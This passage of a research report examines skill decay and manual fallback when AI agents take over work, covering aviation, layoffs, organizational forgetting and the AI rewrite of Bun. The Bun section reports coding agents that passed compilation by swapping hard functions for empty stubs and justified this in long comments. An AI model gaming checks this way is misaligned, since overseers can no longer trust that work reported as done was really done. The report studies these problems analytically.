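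Long experience may still help by making a skill more durable. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand control applies to pilots who once mastered that skill, and might not hold if training emphasized it less. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the operators who come after the first generation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were at the controls. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, attributes what followed to ice crystals that probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode. The copilots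 made inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the aircraft, did not connect the lost speed readings with the procedure for that problem, and never recognized that the aircraft had stalled. It was already in the stall when the captain returned, a minute and a half after the readings failed. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the failure, killing all 228 people aboard.

The AF447 crash is a clear example of a sudden handover but a poor measure of skill decay. Flightglobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash* quotes the BEA, which attributed the pilots' excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The BEA added that a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude made the problem worse. Pilots who have hardly ever flown by hand at 35,000 feet have little of that skill to lose, so this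 part looks more like never-skilling than deskilling. The BEA also examined how the flight directors and the stall warning worked, and treated these as questions of cockpit design, separate from training.

The simulator results help a little to separate these causes. When Casner and colleagues blocked the airspeed sensors in the simulator, almost every pilot came close to a stall, so experienced pilots can mishandle this fault without the shock of real danger. Unlike the Air France crew, though, nearly all of them eventually diagnosed it. The crew's greater shock and the difficulty of flying at high altitude may explain part of that difference.

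Other crews have handled sudden failures well. Ebbatson describes a 2008 incident in which a computer fault abruptly pitched another A330 nose-down during cruise. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their flying. Pilots of highly automated aircraft can evidently keep the necessary skills, though neither a single success nor a single crash shows how common this is.

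### Rules and advice on manual flying

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that manual handling errors had increased. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload was low, both in training and on normal flights.

Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. FAA officials estimated that automation was on for 90% of flight time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analysed their own data on autopilot use, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged it allowed it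 only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely if ever flew in such environments. A pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

Asking the pilots would not have filled the gap. The auditors cite *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), in which 80% of 30 airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But when Gillen had them fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, they averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on a five-point scale on which the FAA standard was 4. These results look much worse than the hand-flying results from the 747 simulator, perhaps because Gillen graded pilots against a licensing standard while Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large deviations. A company that tests its staff's unaided work could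 likewise find either a serious decline or hardly any, depending on the standard it sets.

The FAA replied that its 2013 training rule already dealt with the problem. The rule added manually flown departures, arrivals and stall recoveries to simulator training, but airlines had until 2019 to comply. The auditors kept their recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

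US airline pilots may not serve unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the preceding 90 days. Gan and Gan (2026) cite this rule in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* and note that nuclear regulators have a similar one for reactor operators. The pilot rule is easy to check, but it mainly protects hand control at the start and end of a flight, the kind of skill that lasted best in the 747 simulator. A pilot can satisfy it while a computer does all the navigation in between. Ordinary US licensing rules, however, reflect the difference between the two kinds of skill. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but may not fly on instruments after a gap of more than six months.

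Since then, the FAA has encouraged more manual flying without setting an amount. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) suggested that crews occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, or entire flights where practicable. It also advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them. This caution is reasonable because the studies link recent practice with better flying but do not show how much practice is enough. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives more detailed guidance, also as recommended practice.

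The European regulator, EASA, is more wary of practising with passengers aboard. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) found that airline policies ranged from using full automation except during takeoff and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA asks airlines to choose the conditions for manual flying carefully and to use flight data to monitor how precisely their pilots fly. These recommendations are not mandatory either, and EASA does not think the concern justifies a binding safety directive.

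Practice can cause accidents, so EASA has a point. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly a manual approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They let the aircraft get too slow, and its tail hit the runway. Pilots he interviewed called manual flying a "catch 22", because switching off the automation adds risk now, but leaving it on erodes the skill they may need later.

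Gan and Gan describe a regulator that encouraged pilots to practice flying by hand and an auditor that later found nobody was measuring that practice. They also acknowledge that none of this evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on later skill. After more than a decade of official encouragement, there is still no good test of whether the advice made pilots better at flying by hand.

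### How far the comparison with office work goes

Settling an insurance claim is more like navigating than steering. A claims handler has to know which step comes next, notice when a figure looks wrong and check it against another source. The 747 pilots had trouble with those skills even though they were on duty and supposedly supervising the computer. This is a reason to doubt that approving an AI agent's finished work keeps employees able to do it themselves.

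A claims handler is rarely under a pilot's time pressure, though, so weak manual skills that could cause a crash in flight might only delay work in an office. Many firms can also pause a process altogether, which a crew in flight cannot do. The comparison with aviation is closer for urgent work such as ambulance dispatch.

Airlines also have safeguards that most firms lack. They put two licensed pilots in the cockpit, have access to simulators in which mistakes are harmless, and must test their crews regularly. Even so, pilots' unaided skills were patchy, and most of the airlines the auditors visited did not know how much their pilots practised. A firm with no tests and no practice requirement should not assume that its staff have kept more of their skill. It does have one advantage, because its employees can practise by hand on copies of real claims without putting anyone at risk, whereas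 pilots have to practise in a simulator or on a flight carrying passengers.

Aviation also prepares mostly for outages. When an autopilot fails, the crew has to fly by hand only until it lands, and engineers can then repair the aircraft. Airlines do not plan to fly their whole schedule manually for months, and they probably could not. Above 29,000 feet, air traffic control now keeps aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically, half the earlier distance, and US airlines have to use autopilots to maintain that spacing. If every airline had to withdraw its autopilots, controllers would presumably have to restore the old spacing, which would leave room for fewer flights. The pilots' record is therefore weak evidence about how organizations would cope with a rollback, when automation is withdrawn for a long time. Airlines would also still have two pilots for every flight during a rollback, whereas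 an automated claims office may have too few people to do the work by hand.

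## How staff numbers and entry-level hiring shrink

After a company automates a process, it may lay off staff, leave posts empty when people quit or retire, or move people to other work. Any of these can leave it with too few people to run the process by hand.

### Transfers, layoffs and empty posts

Transfers are the easiest to reverse. If a claims handler has moved to complex cases, her manager can ask for her back within days, and she still knows the company's policies and computer systems. Her skill at the old task will have faded somewhat, and the company has to reassign or drop her new work. In customer service, that new work may be the bigger obstacle to moving people back. eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What's left for human agents?* cites a Gartner survey in which 85% of service managers were giving their agents more duties as AI reduced customer contacts.

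Layoffs remove many people at once, but the company knows who they were and can try to rehire those still looking for work. It probably has little time to do so, even though Goldman Sachs's economists found that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

Leaving posts empty is the gentlest way to reduce staff and the hardest to reverse. People leave one at a time over several years, when they retire or choose another job. To restore the team, the company has to recruit and train beginners, with fewer experienced colleagues left to teach them. Leaving posts empty may also be the most common way to reduce staff. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that human resources executives see the effects of AI more in merged roles and avoided hiring than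 in layoffs.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies announced and attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman also modeled AI's net effect on jobs in the affected industries and estimated a loss of about 11,000 a month as of June 2026. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is consistent with companies cutting many jobs without announcing it.

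Companies' stated reasons for layoffs are also unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. That drop is too large to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace people, but a few large announcements could produce it, and so could a change in what companies like to tell investors. SIEPR notes that some of these layoffs seem intended to free up cash for AI investment, or to shed people hired too eagerly during the pandemic. Other companies may understate AI's role. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) describes many organizations as hesitant to admit how much AI has driven their layoffs.

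A company's real reason for layoffs matters less for manual fallback capacity than for economics. A company that lays off claims handlers to pay for computing power loses the same people as one whose AI has replaced them. But if falling sales have eliminated the work, nobody will need to do it by hand.

Layoff counts could still rise. Goldman expects companies to keep hiring and firing rarely for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). It also found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The low layoff figures of late 2026 are therefore weak evidence that companies mean to keep these people.

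### Call centres

Headcount figures don't depend on the reasons employers give for cutting jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that the world's call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount had fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, after no such fall in the previous 62. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment had tracked other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing, which a general slump would not explain.

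The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippines' outsourcing industry, which also includes IT and back-office work, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) adds that job growth there is slowing while revenue rises. Both trends are compatible with a global decline in jobs if some work is moving from richer countries to cheaper ones. AI may even help it move. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. Falling headcount in rich countries could therefore mean that a company such as a bank has replaced its own agents with a contractor's or with a chatbot, and these create different fallback problems.

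A 5.3% fall would leave the average call centre with nearly all its staff, though that average may include many centres that have cut nobody and a few that have cut most of their agents. Former agents also tend to stay in related work. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the agents who moved went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved to better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Call centres could probably rehire some of their former agents by offering a modest raise.

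### Fewer beginners

The most detailed evidence on junior hiring comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million US employees at firms that used the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could take on. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

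Companies opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much in the most exposed group of occupations as in the least exposed one. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to hand over tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work. The work most likely to need a manual fallback therefore has fewer beginners. Experienced staff are still there for now, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

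Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen stress in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that it is much less certain whether AI caused the gap. When they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The most exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, and about 13 points of their roughly 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom.

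The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap between the most and least exposed groups. From 2022 to 2024, that gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and chance could explain those 2 points. The gap is similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The finding is therefore more secure for insurers and software firms than for schools or hospitals.

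In the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call it a flawed diagnosis to blame AI for the fall in entry-level hiring. One rival explanation they have raised is that interest rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with a measure of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. But the measure relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on entry-level hiring, cites a New York Fed analysis in which job postings in AI-exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT appeared.

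Studies comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't have produced conflicting results. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, summarizes studies on both sides. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment at US firms that adopted AI fell sharply relative to firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. Lambert and Schindler attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work.

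Unemployment figures can miss a fall in entry-level hiring. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works as a home health aide counts as employed, even though the software firm still lacks a junior programmer. Entry-level hiring could therefore have fallen even though *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu got the same result after adding people who want a job but have stopped looking, a group that Ozimek and Goldschlag warn the unemployment rate leaves out.

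The cause of the shortage of beginners mainly affects how long it lasts. If high interest rates are responsible, hiring should recover when rates fall, but if the cause is AI, companies have no obvious reason to resume hiring until something goes wrong.

### From missing beginners to missing experts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claims department has 60 experienced handlers and loses a tenth of them each year. It replaces them with six trainees who have just finished five years on the job. If the department hires its last trainees in 2025, they finish in 2030, so it still has 60 experienced handlers until then and the first shortfall appears in 2031. If managers respond by hiring again in 2032, only 32 experienced handlers are left by the end of 2036, and the new trainees don't finish until 2037.

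Managers may well not react to the shortage in 2031. If AI agents are settling most of the claims, the department does not need 60 experienced people for its daily work, and the shortage causes trouble only when the agents have to stop. The trainees who are hired may also learn less than their predecessors if AI does most of the work they would have practiced on.

A smaller cut in hiring does far less damage. If the department hires a fifth fewer trainees, roughly the size of the gap in the payroll data, it still has about 52 experienced handlers at the end of 2040. The danger is greatest at companies that stop hiring beginners altogether. They can try to recruit experienced people from competitors, which works as long as competitors have kept training them.

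### Rehiring after AI layoffs

Several surveys suggest that companies often reverse AI layoffs. The most widely quoted is Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026). Careerminds, which sells outplacement services and workforce-planning software, surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs of any kind in the previous 12 months. Innovative Human Capital reports that the survey took place on February 12–14, 2026. Just over three-quarters of respondents said their organization had laid people off because of technology such as AI. Among organizations that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half.

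PropertyCasualty360 misreported these figures, writing that about two-thirds of the organizations had rehired some of the laid-off employees. Careerminds counted refilled roles, which can go to new people. This matters for fallback because a new person has to learn the job that a returning handler already knows. The Careerminds headline that 75% of organizations found the cuts "cost more than they saved" is also wrong. By its own figures, 30.9% lost money after paying to refill the roles, and another 42.4% broke even.

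Other surveys found lower rates of rehiring. In an Orgvue survey reported by HRTechEdge, 32% of organizations that cut jobs in the hope of AI savings later rehired staff, and Rework cites a similar figure of 29% from the recruitment firm Robert Half. Employers refill some roles after any round of layoffs. HR Dive describes an earlier Careerminds survey about layoffs in general, in which nearly half of respondents said their organizations had refilled up to a quarter of the roles within a year.

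The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Careerminds reports that Klarna's headcount fell from 5,500 to 3,400 while the company publicly declared that AI could do every job humans do. Customer satisfaction then dropped sharply, and by mid-2025 the chief executive had started rehiring. Careerminds doesn't say how many people Klarna hired, how many were former employees or how long the service took to recover. The case therefore shows that a company can publicly reverse its position, but it is poor evidence that Klarna regained its earlier capacity.

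This rehiring may mean that companies can replace lost staff whenever they need to, or only while their former staff are still available. Careerminds found that about 70% of rehiring organizations had begun within six months, and only 2.1% had waited more than a year. These figures are limited evidence of quick recovery because the survey covered people who had made layoffs in the past 12 months, so it could hardly have found longer delays. They don't show what happens when a company tries to rebuild a team after three or four years.

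Rehiring may be harder than the totals suggest. Of the respondents, 32.9% said they had lost critical skills with the people they laid off, and 28.1% said the remaining staff could not fill the gap. These are managers' impressions, from a survey by a company that benefits when layoffs look risky, but they fit the view that a company needs particular people back, at least for skilled work. For simple work, such as handling spoiled-food claims, the optimistic view is probably right, because a company can hire almost anyone to do it.

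The companies in these surveys also changed course early, often because the AI had disappointed them, and many of the remaining staff still remembered the old routine. A company that found a dangerous flaw after four years of good service would have neither advantage. If other customers of the same AI supplier found it at the same time, they would all compete to hire the same few experienced people.

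## How procedures and shared know-how are lost

A company that has again found enough claims handlers still has to teach them how to do the work. Its manuals cover part of what they need to know. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and some of it is held by a team as a whole.

### What a manual leaves out

A manual for spoiled-food claims can state the payout limit and list the exclusions. It probably won't mention that a claim for a freezer full of lobster should be checked more closely, or that a certain person at the power company will confirm an outage by phone. *Managing Organizational Learning Cycles*, an article in The Systems Thinker, argues that written records hold only a small fraction of what a firm's employees know. It doesn't measure that fraction, which must vary a lot. The rules for small, simple payouts might fit on a few pages, but the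 judgment needed to investigate a suspicious house fire would not.

Owning the right equipment doesn't make up for lost know-how either. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on the work of the physicist César Hidalgo, gives an example from the early textile industry. Moses Brown, of New England, had acquired a spinning machine built by two Scotsmen who had seen Richard Arkwright's system in Britain. They did not know how to operate the machine, which had flaws. Proper production began only after Samuel Slater, an experienced operator, arrived from Britain and fixed the machines. Reinstalled claims software would presumably be easier to work out than a faulty spinning machine.

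The essay adds that some expertise lies in working relationships. A handler may do good work partly because she knows which colleague to ask about flood exclusions. If that colleague leaves, her work suffers too, but a list of the skills lost with him would not include this effect.

### How a manual goes out of date

When people process claims by hand, they find the mistakes in the manual. If the payout limit changes and nobody updates the manual, a handler pays the wrong amount, a customer complains and a supervisor corrects the manual. After automation, nobody follows the manual, so its mistakes cause no trouble. When the insurer changes a rule, someone updates the AI agents' instructions because the next claim depends on them, but nobody has a pressing reason to update the manual.

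Even infrequent rule changes can soon make a manual unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that each rule has a 2% chance of changing in any month. After a year, about 78% of the rules in the manual would still be right, but if a claim depends on ten rules, the chance that all ten are still right would be about 9%. In practice, insurers probably revise a few rules often and leave most alone, so the manual would stay reliable for some claims and become useless for others, and a new handler would have trouble telling which.

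Meanwhile, the working rules move into prompts and configuration files. In a May 2026 project, for example, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he corrected the agents mainly by editing their instructions. When some agents began to undo each other's work, he banned the commands responsible. Others got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stubs and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. These instructions mostly record lessons about managing AI agents and would be of limited use to someone translating the program by hand.

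People can read a prompt, but some of the logic isn't written down anywhere. An AI claims agent might treat a four-hour power cut as long enough to spoil the food in a fridge, only because that threshold comes from the underlying model. Nobody at the company chose four hours, and the next version of the model may use six. Staff can stop being aware of such logic altogether, as the accountants did at the firm that withdrew its automation.

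### Experience as a stock

Organizational forgetting is the decline of an organization's productive know-how over time. Economists measure it by treating experience as a stock that production adds to and time wears away:

$$K_{t+1} = qK_t + y_t$$

Here $K_t$ is the stock of experience in month $t$, $q$ is the share the organization keeps from one month to the next, and $y_t$ is new output, such as the number of ships finished. If $q = 1$, the organization loses no experience, so every ship it ever built still counts in full.

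The labor needed for one unit, $L$, falls as the stock $K$ grows, following a learning curve $L = AK^{-b}$, where $A$ is a constant and $b$ is how strongly experience reduces labor. Engineers long used a rule of thumb from 1930s aircraft production that labor per plane falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, which corresponds to $b \approx 0.32$.

If production stops, the stock of experience halves in $\ln 0.5 / \ln q$ months, where $q$ is the fraction retained each month. This takes about three months if an organization loses 20% a month, and about 13.5 months if it loses 5%.

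Researchers cannot observe $K$ directly, so they look for the values of $q$ and $b$ that best fit the data on labor hours and output. Anything else that slows work after a quiet period, such as a shortage of parts, can therefore look like forgetting. This is the main reason the estimates are disputed.

### Shipyards and airliners

The best-known estimates come from American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty ships during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* reports that Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge each month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have between 3% and 14% of its knowledge left after a year.

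Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records in the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships. With this better data, he found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Later writers disagree about the size of his estimates. The essay on Hidalgo's work puts them at 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 48% to 69% of the know-how after a year. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, report that 35% would be left, a loss of about 8% a month.

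In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the labor hours that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the hours had fallen to about a sixth of what the first plane took. They then rose again, even though Lockheed's cumulative experience was still growing. When Benkard allowed experience to fade in his model, the unexplained variation (the sum of squared errors) fell from 12.9 to 2.9. His preferred estimate is that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience each month, or 61% over a year.

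Benkard attributed the forgetting mostly to staff turnover. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and the company laid off workers during the slumps. Under the union contract, senior workers could take over the jobs of junior ones, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into new positions, and the company had to retrain them. Only about 70% of the experience from earlier models carried over to a later one with a shorter fuselage. Benkard's estimate of forgetting fell when he took this into account.

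Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations work at least as well as forgetting. Two of the three had analyzed the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, as economists at McDonnell Douglas. Their model includes strikes, parts shortages and the grounding of planes already in service, which can lead airlines to demand parts from unfinished planes. According to *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011), a summary for the Minneapolis Fed, the model tracked the MD-80's costs very closely without organizational forgetting. When the model was applied to the L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role than in Benkard's analysis. However, the model used a proxy for parts shortages at Lockheed because Kleiner and his colleagues had no data on them. Benkard had also considered strikes and materials shortages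 but rejected them as explanations, partly because labor hours peaked more than two years after Lockheed's 1977 strike.

Kleiner and colleagues also found that costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Supervisors had worked on the production line during the strikes, which presumably kept some know-how in use. This is encouraging for a company facing an outage, since its staff would be returning to a familiar task after a short break. It is weaker evidence about a rollback after several years, when the supervisors may never have done the work themselves.

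### Ambulance crews in Mississippi

The ship and aircraft studies used data on whole organizations, so they could not show whether know-how was lost because employees forgot it or because they left. David and Brachet were able to separate the two because they had records of which paramedic attended each of about 613,000 ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. They measured performance by the time from the alert to arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes in the later years they analyzed. Ambulance companies send the closest free crew, so experienced paramedics don't systematically get the easier cases.

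Overall, the companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, or about 25% over a year. They kept 77% a quarter for paramedics who stayed and 37% for those who left. A company therefore lost 23% of an employee's accumulated experience each quarter to skill decay, and another 40% when the employee left. David and Brachet calculate that if a newcomer replaces the average paramedic, turnover accounts for about 62% of organizational forgetting and skill decay for 38%.

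The figure for people who left is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 51%. But even at 51%, turnover would cause slightly more loss than skill decay. As a check, David and Brachet ran the same analysis on ambulance dispatch times, which paramedics cannot influence, and found no sign of learning or forgetting.

They also tested whether experience with medical emergencies, such as strokes and heart attacks, made paramedics faster with injured patients, and found little evidence that it did. This is discouraging for companies that move claims handlers to complex cases and count on them to remember how to handle simple ones. Simple and complex claims may have more in common than injuries and medical emergencies do, but practice with complex claims doesn't guarantee that handlers will stay good at simple ones.

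The table compares the estimates, converted to the same units. The pizza figure, which David and Brachet quote from earlier research, comes from franchises with high staff turnover.

| Setting and source | Experience left after a year without output | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza franchises, quoted by David and Brachet | 5% | 3 months |
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 3–14% | 2–4 months |
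| Ambulance companies, David and Brachet | 24% | 6 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's rate according to David and Brachet | 35% | 8 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's rate according to the essay on Hidalgo | 48–69% | 11–23 months |
| L-1011 airliners, Benkard | 61% | 17 months |

A large loss of experience can have a small effect on the work. A paramedic who lost half her stock of experience would take about one minute longer on a 36-minute run, by David and Brachet's estimates. But a factory that lost half its stock would need 54% to 67% more labor for each plane, by Benkard's estimates. The difference comes from $b$, which is about 0.04 for the paramedics and between 0.6 and 0.75 for the aircraft workers. A company needs to know both $b$ and the share of experience it has lost to tell how much its fallback capacity has shrunk.

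### What changes when AI does the work

In all of these studies, people did the work throughout. In an AI-run claims department, output continues but people produce little of it, and only the work they do themselves adds to their experience. If people's output is constant at $y$, their stock of experience settles at $y/(1-q)$, which is proportional to that output. If they used to handle every claim and now handle 5%, their collective experience will eventually fall to 5% of its earlier level, whatever $q$ is. The rate of forgetting determines only how fast it falls. At a loss of 5% a month, 56% remains after one year and 20% after three. At 20% a month, only 12% remains after one year.

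With so little experience left, handling a claim would take about 12% longer if claims work resembled ambulance work, and about 2.6 times as long under the engineers' 20% rule. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data behind the formulas. They also assume that people learn nothing about how to make decisions by approving an agent's. If each approval gave a tenth as much experience as handling a claim by hand, the stock of experience would settle at nearly 15%. The airline pilots lost track of their route after years of supervising a computer, which suggests that watching preserves little skill, but none of these studies measured that effect.

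The table gives no rate of organizational forgetting for AI-run work because no one has measured it. The usual method would not produce one, because it detects the loss from rising costs, such as the increase in Lockheed's labor hours. In an automated claims department, costs and payment times stay good as long as the agents are running, so managers have no figures from which to estimate $q$.

### A million lines in eleven days

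At software companies, AI can also produce a system faster than anyone can learn how it works. The Bun translation is an extreme case. Sumner used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. The Rust version was ready in 11 days, and the change added just over a million lines. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

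AI agents also did most of the reviewing. At least two agents looked for faults in each piece of code that another had written, and then Bun's existing tests checked the whole program. Sumner read the translation guides, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and compared much of the code with the original himself. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected that the million lines had had no human review, according to 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. By Sumner's account, that is an exaggeration, but nobody can have read all the code before it was merged, since a million lines in 11 days is about 3,800 lines an hour around the clock.

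The result works well enough for wide use. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since June 2026, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of the tool.

Passing tests and satisfied users are evidence that a program works, but not that anyone could repair it unaided. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which the new version did worse than the old one. In one of them, an agent had filled in a temporary number and left an accurate, well-placed comment that a later phase should replace it, but nobody did. The temporary number reduced how many long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran into the limit.

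Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig version understands the new code. He had the agents translate file by file and keep the original structure for this reason, and the samples he prints do look very similar. His answer was reasonable in 2026, when the team still included people who knew the old code. They were like Bainbridge's first operators, who had run the plant by hand before they supervised it. The answer will get weaker as the program changes, because Sumner plans to gradually rework the code into a more typical Rust style, and new employees will never have known the Zig version.

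AI agents are making many of the changes, too. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that open pull requests from the project's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days in July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later reported more than 5,000 open pull requests in all. Over the preceding month, the bot had made about 15,800 commits (recorded changes) and Sumner had made 790. Both writers are critics of the rewrite, and these counts are a crude measure of how well people understand the code, because a commit can be trivial and an open pull request is not yet part of the program. Still, the bot made about 20 commits for each of Sumner's, so he can hardly be studying them all closely.

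Bun's team may not always have access to the AI. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when Gergely met Sumner, the model used for the translation was unavailable because of US export controls. Another model could perhaps have replaced it, but if all such models were withdrawn, the team would have to maintain the program with whoever understood it at that point.

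### Documentation written by AI

The same project is also good evidence that AI can recover know-how that nobody had written down and that few teams would have paid people to document. In the Zig version, programmers had to keep track of when each piece of memory was still in use, and Sumner said one of their methods was to "pay really close attention". Before the translation, agents read every data structure in the program, traced how the code used each field and recorded how long it had to stay in memory, and other agents checked the entries. Sumner also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide.

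Some developers think dependence on old code matters less than it once did. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks the JavaScript runtime Bun could now be rewritten in almost any programming language in a week or two. That is plausible if AI does the rewriting, and it makes a company less dependent on any one language, but it doesn't help a company that has to work without AI.

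The most useful application of AI for manual fallback is probably keeping manuals up to date. An insurer could have an AI rewrite the claims manual whenever someone changes the agents' instructions, which would remove the main reason manuals go stale. The insurer would have to store the manual where staff could reach it with the AI switched off. Staff would still lack practice, and the manual would still omit anything nobody had told the AI or left in its records.

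The manual would also be least trustworthy if the insurer withdrew its agents for safety reasons. For example, the insurer might withdraw them because they had been wrongly rejecting claims from one group of customers. If the AI had drafted the manual from the agents' past decisions, handlers who followed it would keep wrongly rejecting claims from that group.

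## Why a firm may let its fallback run down knowingly

An insurer could prevent much of this loss by having its staff settle some claims by hand while the AI agents are still working. But that practice reduces output today, because people settle claims more slowly or less accurately than the agents, and it benefits the insurer only if the agents fail or the insurer withdraws them. A well-informed manager may decide that it isn't worth the money.

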